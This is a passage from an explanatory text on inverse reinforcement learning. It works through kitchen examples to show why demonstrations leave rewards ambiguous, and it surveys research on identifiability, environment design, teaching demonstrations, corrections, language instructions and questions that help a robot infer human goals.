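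R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. P_a₁ is a table of transition probabilities for the person's usual action. The entry in row i, column j is the chance of moving from state i to state j. P_a is the same table for the alternative action a. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is the discount factor. The inequality has to hold in every state.

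*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives the condition from the values of the states. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the person goes next, so V = R + γP_a₁V, which gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Here P_a₁V is the average value of the next state if the person acts as usual, and P_aV is the same average for the alternative action. The condition therefore means that the person could never expect to reach a better next state by doing something else.

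Suppose there are only two states, being at the tap, with reward y, and being elsewhere, with reward x. From either state the person can choose to be at the tap or elsewhere next, and always chooses the tap. With γ = 0.9, being at the tap has a value of 10y and being elsewhere has a value of x + 9y. In both states the condition becomes 10y − (x + 9y) ≥ 0, which simplifies to y ≥ x, so we learn only that the tap is at least as rewarding as anywhere else. Rewards of 0 elsewhere and 1 at the tap fit, but so do −100 and −99, which describe someone who is miserable everywhere and slightly less so at the tap.

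A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition in any environment, because multiplying a column of zeros by any matrix gives zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. Under this reward every action is equally good, so whatever the person does is optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

Many answers remain even after we rule out such trivial ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, in every environment, is optimal under some reward function. For example, we could assign a reward of 0 to whatever the person does in each state and −1 to anything else. A perfect fit is no evidence that the person was pursuing anything, because a flexible enough reward function also fits the behavior of someone wandering at random.

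### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell added two criteria to choose among the compatible rewards. The first favours rewards that give the person's action the largest total margin over the next-best action across all states. The second favours simple rewards by subtracting λ times the total size of the rewards from this total, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. The observer also has to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling them would always double the margin.

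In the tap example, the quantity to maximise is 2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|). The answer depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with the person:

| Limits on the rewards | λ | Reward elsewhere | Reward at the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −100 to 100 | 1 | −100 | 100 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the result is the zero reward again. Zhu and colleagues prove that this happens in every problem once λ reaches some threshold, here 2, and they suggest setting λ just below it. They say users can set the limits to their "favorite positive number", since this changes the size of the rewards but not which states have one.

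These criteria are conventions, because the observed behaviour would be the same even if they selected the wrong reward. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea every morning, and the margin criterion will make that preference look as strong as the limits allow. Under the simplicity criterion, someone who cares a little about many things will look like someone who cares about a few. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell acknowledged that other heuristics might be useful.

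The conventions can still work well. Zhu and colleagues tested them on a simulated grid of 256 squares, where the optimal action was known in every square. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random reward would score about 0 and a perfect match 1), and it led to the right action in 94 per cent of squares. They could check this only because they had written the true reward themselves. They warn that if a demonstrator switches between conflicting subgoals, the method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere, so they split such recordings into parts and fit a reward to each.

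*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another convention. It selects one reward compatible with the demonstrations by least squares, and proves how accurately a finite amount of data can estimate that reward. This guarantee makes the result reproducible, but the person's own reward may be another compatible one.

### How a means can look like an end

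One kind of ambiguity moves reward from one part of a path to another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way of training artificial agents. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the learner ends up doing. *Potential shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

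R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential has to be zero in any state where the task ends.

Suppose a person walks from A to B to C. The only reward is 1 for entering C, which ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose also that B has a potential of 5, while A and C have potentials of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
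| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The walk from A to C is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one. From B, going on to C is now worth −4 instead of 1, and staying at B forever is worth −5 instead of 0. Going on is still better by 1, so the best behaviour hasn't changed.

This works for any potentials because the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term disappears when the task ends or as n grows. Every complete plan from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour unless we know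 more about the environment.

Let A be the kitchen door, B the tap and C a full kettle. Under the original reward, the person wants a full kettle and goes to the tap to get one. Under the shaped reward, the person enjoys arriving at the tap, dislikes filling the kettle, and fills it only because staying at the tap is worse. The second account is implausible, but it predicts the same actions in every state, so an observer cannot rule it out with any number of recordings from this kitchen.

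In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain that demonstrations leave the reward undetermined because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what it leads to. Suppose someone at the door goes to the tap nine times in ten and otherwise waits. With β at 1, going to the tap must be worth 2.20 more than waiting. The person may enjoy walking to the tap, or the walk may be worth nothing and the tap may be useful for what comes next. Any split of the 2.20 between these two explanations gives the same odds of nine to one.

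### When the layout changes

The two accounts of the kettle can predict very different behaviour in another kitchen. Suppose a door separates A from B and opens only when pushed. A learner that stores rewards by state and action could record 4.5 for pushing at A and 0 for pulling. Then someone rehangs the door so that it opens only when pulled, and pushing at A now leaves the person at A.

Under the original reward, the best plan is to pull the door and carry on to C, for a total of 0.9. Under the stored shaped reward, that plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, while pushing the closed door gives a reward of 4.5 every time, which totals 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 over an endless future. The learner therefore keeps pushing the door for ever. In the old kitchen, a deduction on leaving B cancelled the 4.5, but in the new one the learner never reaches B, so the deduction never applies.

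Storing rewards by transition helps only if the learner fills in the right numbers. The shaping formula gives 0 for a push that leads from A back to A, which would remove the problem. But nobody in the old kitchen ever pushed the door and stayed at A, so the recordings provide no evidence for 0 over 4.5 or any other number.

Rewards on transitions add their own ambiguity. Suppose running the tap fills the kettle 98 times in 100 and splashes the person the other two. A reward of 1 for a fill and 0 for a splash averages 0.98, as does a reward of 0 for a fill and 49 for a splash. Someone who wants only to be splashed would therefore run the tap exactly as often as someone who wants only a full kettle. If a plumber then fits a tap that always fills the kettle and never splashes, running it is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

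In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function compatible with the demonstrations gives the action that average reward there. This holds even if the observer knows the value of every action in the old environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome, so an observer with good reason to rule that out is better off.

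### What can make the reward identifiable?

The main theorems on how much ambiguity remains under different assumptions come from Skalse and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). All assume a known environment and enough data to determine the policy exactly.

| What the observer knows | Further assumptions | What stays undetermined | Source |
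|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every equally good action | None | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Skalse and colleagues |
| A Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy | β is known | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes | Skalse and colleagues |
| Two maximum causal entropy policies | Same reward, but sufficiently different environments or discount factors | A constant added to every reward | Cao and colleagues |
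| A maximum causal entropy policy with a deadline | Certain outcomes, a reward that doesn't change over time, and sufficiently varied routes | A constant | Kim and colleagues |
| A maximum causal entropy policy | The reward depends only on the state, actions have certain outcomes, and the states are linked as described below | A constant | Cao and colleagues |

The constant is harmless in a task of fixed or endless length, because it adds the same amount to every plan. (If the person can end the task early, it acts as a payment or charge for every extra step, and does affect behaviour.)

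If the behavioural model is right, how often a person makes a mistake shows how much worse the mistake is than the best action. A perfect planner who always goes to the tap reveals only that y ≥ x. If someone goes there nine times in ten and β is 1, y has to exceed x by 2.44, because the discounted difference must be 2.20.

Even so, demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined when it can depend on the action. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value to each state and still find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. If all seven actions were available in each of the kitchen's 200 states, the reward function would consist of 1,400 numbers. The policy gives only six independent probabilities per state, since the seven must add up to one, so it provides 1,200 constraints and leaves 200 numbers free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement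 Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for states and actions that never occur.

A second environment or discount factor helps by changing how much the future counts. For example, someone with the same reward as the tea-maker but a discount factor of 0 ignores what the tap leads to, and will prefer walking to the tap over waiting only if the walk itself is more rewarding. Comparing this person with the tea-maker separates immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues require that no reassignment of future value, other than adding constants, could look the same in both cases. They also point out that when the two cases barely meet this requirement, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

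A deadline has a similar effect on a single person. With one step left and nothing to gain afterwards, only the immediate reward matters, so the last choices show what each action is worth in itself. Earlier choices then show how the rewards in different states compare. Cao and colleagues, who generalised Kim and colleagues' theorem, show that this works if, for example, the person can stay put at the start and the deadline is at least one step longer than the trip to the furthest state. On the five-by-five kitchen floor, someone starting in a corner needs eight steps to reach the opposite corner, so a deadline of nine steps would be enough. But the observer has to know how the person acts in each square with each number of steps left, which takes a great many recordings.

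Whether a person can stay put affects what an observer can infer about their preferences. Suppose the floor is coloured like a chessboard and the person must move to a neighbouring square at every step. They then alternate between black and white whatever route they choose. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because each bonus is cancelled by the next step's penalty, which is discounted to 0.9. An observer could conclude that the person likes black squares, and no recording of their movements could rule this out. If the person were free to wait, someone who liked black squares would linger on them.

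The same example explains the condition on state-only rewards. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if a single step from some state could lead to either, or if a chain of such links connects them. If the person must always move, squares are linked only to others of the same colour, and the chessboard pattern remains possible. If the person can also wait, someone on a black square can end up on either colour, so the colours are linked. Cao and colleagues' result tightens the guarantee behind Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, whose original conditions they found imprecise about which actions had to be available.

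Another advantage of assuming that only states matter is that the data can contradict the assumption. The kitchen's 1,200 facts have to agree with just 200 state values, and for most policies no set of values will fit. If none fits, the person also cares about actions, or the behavioural model is wrong. None of these theorems covers the case where the model is wrong, and leaving the model open allows still more rewards to fit, as a later section explains.

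### Features the recordings never test

Modeling the reward as a weighted sum of features leaves fewer numbers to estimate, but the demonstrations must still provide evidence for each weight. Suppose the kitchen light was on during every recording and the person had no way to turn it off. In the path-level model, the light then adds the same amount to the reward of every possible path. This multiplies each path's unnormalized probability and the sum Z by the same factor, so the path probabilities don't change. The light's observed count always equals its expected count, so the gradient for its weight is zero and the weight stays at its starting value. If the program began with random weights, it will report a random preference about lighting. This becomes a problem when a robot using these weights has to choose between a lit corridor and a dark one.

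Demonstrations also can't determine how strongly a person wants to avoid something they could have done but never did. Suppose a cat sleeps on the shorter of two routes, and the person takes the longer one on all ten trips. A penalty for passing the cat that puts the longer route's reward 5 above the shorter one's gives those ten trips a probability of 93.5 per cent, while one that puts it 10 above gives them 99.95 per cent. A larger penalty always fits slightly better, so there is no best value. The trips make a small penalty unlikely but can't distinguish a large one from an enormous one. The estimate therefore depends on when the program stops or how strongly it discourages large weights.

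Hand-written rewards have the same gap, because designers write them with particular environments in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a designer's reward as evidence about the true objective, interpreted in light of the environment it was written for. The agent then plans cautiously in new environments. The same caution makes sense for weights learned from demonstrations, since a weight of zero may mean that the person doesn't care about a feature or only that no demonstration has tested it.

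### Working with the whole set

An observer can keep the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward compatible with the behaviour and the assumptions, instead of choosing one reward. In the two-state tap problem, this set consists of every pair with y ≥ x. Ng and Russell's condition is linear, so any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. The set therefore includes a continuous range of rewards between the one in which the person wants a full kettle and the one in which they love the tap.

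More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the set of rewards that predict the same behaviour, and neither does Bayes' rule. Each demonstration multiplies the probabilities of these rewards by the same factor, so their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior. An observer who began by thinking one of them twice as likely as another will still think so after a million recordings.

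The observer can look for conclusions that hold for every reward in the set. Skalse and colleagues use this to test whether a use of the inferred reward tolerates the ambiguity. Planning the best behaviour in the same environment passes the test, whether the demonstrator was optimal, was Boltzmann-rational or followed the maximum causal entropy model. The original and shaped rewards both send a robot from A to B to C, so it can be given either. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is a use of this kind.

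A robot that can't carry out the best plan needs a reward that also ranks the alternatives. Suppose it learned a reward that gives 0 for whatever the person would do and −1 for anything else. If its gripper is too weak to lift the kettle, it has to choose among actions the person would never take, and flooding the kitchen scores the same −1 as stepping to the left. Skalse and colleagues suggest that, since learning algorithms often miss the best policy, it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

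Predicting what someone will do after the environment changes also fails the test, as the rehung door shows. Cao and colleagues compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour may not hold after a reform.

Explaining why the person acted leaves even less room for ambiguity in the inferred reward. Joar Skalse argues in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that, for this purpose, the inferred preferences have to capture the person's true intentions as faithfully as possible. For example, the same walk to the kettle can be optimal under two reward functions, even if only one of them implies that the person wanted the kettle.

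The goal calculations in earlier sections avoided this problem, and made the kettle 88 per cent likely after only three steps, because the list of candidates was so short. Each candidate rewarded only reaching one place, where the task ended, so someone who walked past the tap and went on to fill the kettle could not have had the tap as their goal. The list did not include a reward of 4.5 for reaching the tap and −4 for filling the kettle. Leaving it out is reasonable given what we know about people and kettles, but that knowledge came from outside the recording.

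## Gathering demonstrations and other evidence that separate the candidates

More recordings of the same task in the same kitchen can't separate goals that call for the same actions there. To narrow the candidates, an observer needs a different kind of evidence, and most kinds require some effort from the person. The observer can rearrange the kitchen and ask for another demonstration, or ask a question that takes the person a moment to answer. The observer can also examine the room as the person left it, which requires no further effort from them.

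### Rearranging the kitchen

The natural first step is to change the environment so that rival goals lead to different actions. Suppose an observer thinks the person's goal is equally likely to be "the kettle is full" or "some vessel is full". If the kettle is the only vessel, watching the person fill it doesn't help the observer tell these goals apart. If there is also a jug nearby and the kettle is farther away, someone who wants a full kettle will still fetch it, while someone who would accept any vessel will tend to take the jug.

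The observer can calculate in advance how much a demonstration in each layout is likely to reveal about the goal. *Expected information gain* is the average drop in uncertainty about the goal, measured in bits. If two goals are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, so a demonstration that was certain to identify the goal would provide one bit. The table uses the path-level model with a cost of 1 per step and β = 1.

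| Layout | Chance of taking the jug if any vessel will do | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| No jug | 0% | 0 bits |
| Jug and kettle equally near | 50% | 0.31 bits |
| Kettle two steps further | 88% | 0.73 bits |
| Kettle four steps further | 98% | 0.93 bits |

Moving the kettle further away makes the demonstration more informative, but someone who wants the kettle then has to walk further. Taking the jug is also more conclusive than taking the kettle. If the kettle is two steps further away than the jug, taking the jug rules out the kettle goal, but taking the kettle leaves an 11 per cent chance that the person would have accepted any vessel.

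Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about rewards new environments can remove. In the endless tasks they study, an observer cannot determine the scale of the rewards, detect a constant added to all of them, or rule out a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the environment. But they prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities and sees a perfect planner's whole policy each time can remove all other ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of environments.

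An observer can use gambles to learn the rewards from only a few environments. Suppose the observer already knows the best state, worth 1, and the worst, worth 0. The next environment lets the person choose, in every state, between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state with equal probability. Someone who stays must value that state at 0.5 or more. Each later environment changes the odds to halve the remaining range, so ten environments locate every state's reward to within about 0.001.

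An observer can't rebuild a kitchen to offer gambles like these, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who has a fixed list of environments to choose from. They show that picking the most revealing environment each time is close to the best possible plan.

Some information isn't worth a demonstration. An observer may be very unsure how much someone likes a corner that no sensible route passes through. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by *regret*, which is how much reward a learner would lose by not knowing the true reward function. The next environment T is the one that achieves

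max over T of min over π of E[ best possible value in T − value of π in T ]

For each environment, the learner finds the policy π with the lowest average regret across the rewards that are still plausible. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest. If it is zero in every available environment, the learner can stop, even if it still can't tell some rewards apart.

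Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and received two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either, and could make a maze impossible to solve.

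They also trained learners on 50 demonstrations each in a continuous maze, where movement isn't limited to squares, and with three simulated bodies. They then tested the learned rewards in environments with new walls, body shapes or gravity. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy.

| Where the demonstrations took place | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
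| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Careful choice clearly helped in the maze and with the swimmer. For the hopper and half-cheetah, random variation did at least as well, so an observer who can't run these calculations may still gain a lot by varying the setting. (Behaviour cloning scored 130 with the swimmer, where the changes hardly affected the right movements.)

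*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the number of demonstrations further. Its method cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then requests each demonstration where the information gain is greatest. It learned rewards that transferred as well as those learned by the methods it was compared with, using as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations.

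If moving the furniture is impractical, the observer can choose where the person starts. In most earlier methods of this kind, the observer asked what the person would do in one particular state. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the situation from which a whole demonstration would be most informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to learn a policy that is probably close to the best, even when the demonstrator is imperfect. Either way, the person has to repeat the task for each demonstration.

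### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who knows that someone is learning from them can choose more informative actions. On the five-by-five kitchen floor from an earlier section, the sink is six steps away whether the person goes east first or north first. Going north first immediately rules out the kettle as the goal, so a person who wants the observer to understand should take that route.

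*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people adjust their behaviour in this way. It compared participants who were just doing a task with others who were showing it to a learner. In one experiment, each colour of floor tile was either safe or lost the participant points, and people who were showing went out of their way to walk on safe colours. Across two experiments, people who were showing changed their behaviour systematically, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from these demonstrations, although they did not take into account that the person was teaching.

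Teaching a task can take more effort than just doing it, and some teaching signals work only if the observer recognises them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetition and exaggeration carry special meaning when both people understand that the action is meant to communicate. An observer who missed this would count an exaggerated detour as wasted steps.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the interaction as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to reveal it, even if doing so slightly lowers the immediate reward.

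In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92 |
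| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 + 50.00 = 51.00 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, because they are worth 0.02 more than one staple and one paperclip. But the robot would then infer that the person wants staples, and the pair would end up with about 4 less in total. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the preference is weak. In simulated navigation tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to inform the robot led to better policies than expert demonstrations did, even with an ordinary maximum entropy learner.

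But a robot may assume the person is teaching when they are only doing the task. Suppose the person takes two steps east, and someone heading for the sink would normally start that way half the time. A robot that takes the steps literally gives the kettle a probability of 67 per cent and waits for the third step, which reveals the goal. A robot that assumes teaching infers that someone who wanted the sink would have gone north, so it immediately becomes certain of the kettle. If the person isn't teaching, this robot will be wrong one time in three. The literal robot's mistake about a teacher delays it by only one step.

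In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019) prove that in any game where a person and robot share a reward, it is safer for the robot to assume the person is simply doing the task (the literal interpretation) than to assume they are teaching. By definition, the literal robot plays the best response to a person who is simply doing the task, so a robot that expects teaching cannot do better with that person. A person who teaches with the literal robot in mind will do at least as well as one who doesn't teach. Experiments with human data also supported the literal interpretation.

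A robot that correctly expects the person to teach can do better still, but it needs a good model of how that person teaches. It is less risky to tell the person that the robot is learning and have the robot interpret their actions literally, and this still gives much of the benefit.

### Failures, corrections and the state of the room

People also produce failed attempts, which are useful if someone labels them as failures. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that every successful recording ends beside a red chair. A failed attempt that also ended there, but with an empty kettle, would show that being near the chair wasn't enough to succeed.

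*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) builds this idea into the maximum causal entropy method. The objective is to match the feature counts of the successful demonstrations while moving away from those of the failures. On simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than standard IRL when there were few successful demonstrations. Labelling a failure takes very little time, but the label doesn't identify what went wrong. If the kettle was empty and on the wrong burner, the observer needs to see another attempt to find out which mattered.

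A correction provides more detail because it shows both what the person rejected and what they preferred. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. In one type of comparison, they assumed that the corrected path was better than the robot's planned path. In another, they assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse before the person stepped in. The first type was particularly useful for inferring the goal, while the second was better for predicting when people would intervene. Neither required the corrected path to be the best possible, which is sensible because someone grabbing a robot's arm may only be trying to prevent a spill.

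The state of a room can contain evidence about preferences even if the observer has seen no actions at all. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Their method considers each possible reward and adds up the probabilities of all the past paths that could have led to the present state:

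P(present state | R) = Σ P(past path | R)

Suppose a vase stands on the direct route from the door to a desk, and going around it takes two extra steps. With a penalty of 1 per step and β at 1, someone who didn't care about the vase would walk straight through it on 88 per cent of trips, so the chance of its surviving three trips would be 0.12³, or about 0.0017. If the person cared about the vase and always went around it, it would certainly survive. Finding it intact after three trips therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about it by about 590.

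An intact vase in a corner where nobody walks is not evidence that the person was careful to avoid it, since it would have survived either way. The observer also has to know how the room works and roughly how long the person has been using it. In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues' method learned to avoid breaking a vase and to continue collecting apples when someone had already started. The method is most useful for revealing what people have been careful not to disturb, which they may never think to demonstrate.

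### Adding a sentence

Telling the observer what matters is often easier than arranging a demonstration that reveals it, but words can be ambiguous too. If someone carries a mug around a table and says only "stay away", they might mean the laptop, the table or another person. The path and the words can each help the observer interpret the other.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine the two with a language model. The model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference, for example as "stay away from the laptop". It then lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Finally, the program trains a neural reward on

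total loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

λ sets how heavily the second part counts. That part penalises the reward for responding to, say, the position of the table if the instruction concerns only the laptop. This addresses the problem of coincidental features directly. Simply deleting the numbers the language model called irrelevant worked poorly, because one mistake could remove something important. A penalty leaves the demonstrations some power to overrule the language model.

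In simulation, the researchers tested the method with preferences over five features, such as the mug's angle and its distance from a person. It needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations on average than a method that used the instruction only as an input to the reward network. They then tested vague instructions, using six simple preferences. The language model's clarifications included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time.

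For the physical robot, two experts provided 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences by guiding the arm by hand. Measured against the best available path, the paths chosen by Masked IRL lost 44.8 per cent less reward than those chosen by the same language-only baseline. With perfect information about which numbers mattered, they lost 59.4 per cent less. The experts were following assigned preferences, so the test measures how well the method recovers a preference that someone has already put into words.

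Demonstrations still have an advantage over language when the teacher and learner perceive a scene differently. *Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game and found that such differences harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A robot that can't tell the good kettle from the old one may learn more from seeing someone pick up the good one than from hearing its name.

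### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot can also work out what it doesn't know and ask. Suppose someone keeps a coffee cup upright on every trip but passes a laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

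P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + …)

A coefficient β near zero for laptop distance means the person wasn't attending to it, while a weight θ near zero means the person doesn't care about it. Either value removes the feature from the formula, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two cases.

Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It names these features and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. When fitting the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily for the named features and the original demonstrations more heavily for the rest.

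They tested the explanations with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. All participants knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions, in a balanced order: the robot gave no guidance, showed its current estimate of the best path, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table gives the average change in reward on a scale where 1 is the full range across the test paths.

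| Guidance before the demonstration | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature produced a small but statistically significant gain, which depended on the reweighting. Without reweighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the reweighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by indicating to the *robot* what the person was probably attending to. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

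Participants still had to move the arm, so the explanations didn't significantly reduce their workload. Five preferred the explanations, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

Choosing between two paths takes less physical effort than demonstrating one. In the coffee example from an earlier section, suppose carrying the coffee over the laptop is as bad as taking some number of extra steps between 2 and 16. The robot can ask whether the person would prefer one crossing or nine extra steps, and the answer halves the range. Three such questions narrow the range to a width of less than two steps, provided the answers are reliable.

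*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the robot's diagnosis to choose these comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated well, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative. In simulation, this improved the reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard active preference learning.

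A user study tested the revised starting beliefs and an explanation of which feature to consider, both separately and together. Twelve participants each experienced all four combinations, answering ten questions about each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

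The researchers compared these participants with the 12 who had given demonstrations after explanations in the previous study. On a standard workload questionnaire, average physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the objectives, so the results show that people can communicate a known preference efficiently, but not that questions help people who haven't decided what they want. In the second study, they also told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected. When people are asked to consider only one feature, their answers no longer show how they would trade it off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations improved at first and then declined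 as the questions continued. A robot should therefore ask a few narrow questions first, then some that involve the whole task.

### Acting so that the goal shows

When talking is inconvenient, a robot can help in a way that leads the person to reveal their goal. Suppose someone is making either a salad or a stew. If the robot brings the ingredients that both dishes need, the person may next put the kale in a bowl or a pan, showing which dish they are making. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) call this a *critical decision point* in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They score each state by how much the person's likely next actions differ between goals. The robot then plans a few moves ahead to reach high-scoring states while still doing useful work.

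They tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, where the person and the robot took turns. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither wasted any.

| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating beliefs without steering the person | 11.0 |

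The information-gain baseline did worse because it often committed the robot to specific ingredients before the recipe was clear. Bringing a spoon helps with both the oatmeal and the parfait, whereas fetching an onion to see how the person reacts can waste a turn.

This kind of evidence takes the person almost no extra effort to provide, because they reveal the goal by continuing to cook. But the humans in the main experiment were simulated, and they followed recipes from the same models that the robot used to interpret them. The real-robot demonstration covered only two meals, and one of the researchers was the cook. The method also assumes that the recipe is on the robot's list and that the cook doesn't change their mind halfway through.

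## Demonstrators who make mistakes, hold false beliefs or are still learning

The methods in earlier sections assume that people mostly do what suits their goals, with an occasional wrong step. The Boltzmann model works well despite these steps if they are random. A wrong step followed by a step back doesn't change the relative probabilities of the goals, and accidental steps in different directions tend to cancel out over many trips.

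Errors that come from a false belief, a habit or a short-sighted plan don't cancel out, because they repeatedly shift the person's choices in the same direction. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for these errors, so an observer who uses it will mistake them for preferences.

### The closed shop

Suppose a person leaves home on a Sunday to buy tea. The corner shop is three minutes' walk east and the supermarket is five minutes' walk west. The corner shop is closed on Sundays, but the person thinks it is open and walks there. An observer knows that the shop is closed and that there is a postbox outside it, and considers two possible goals, buying tea and posting a letter.

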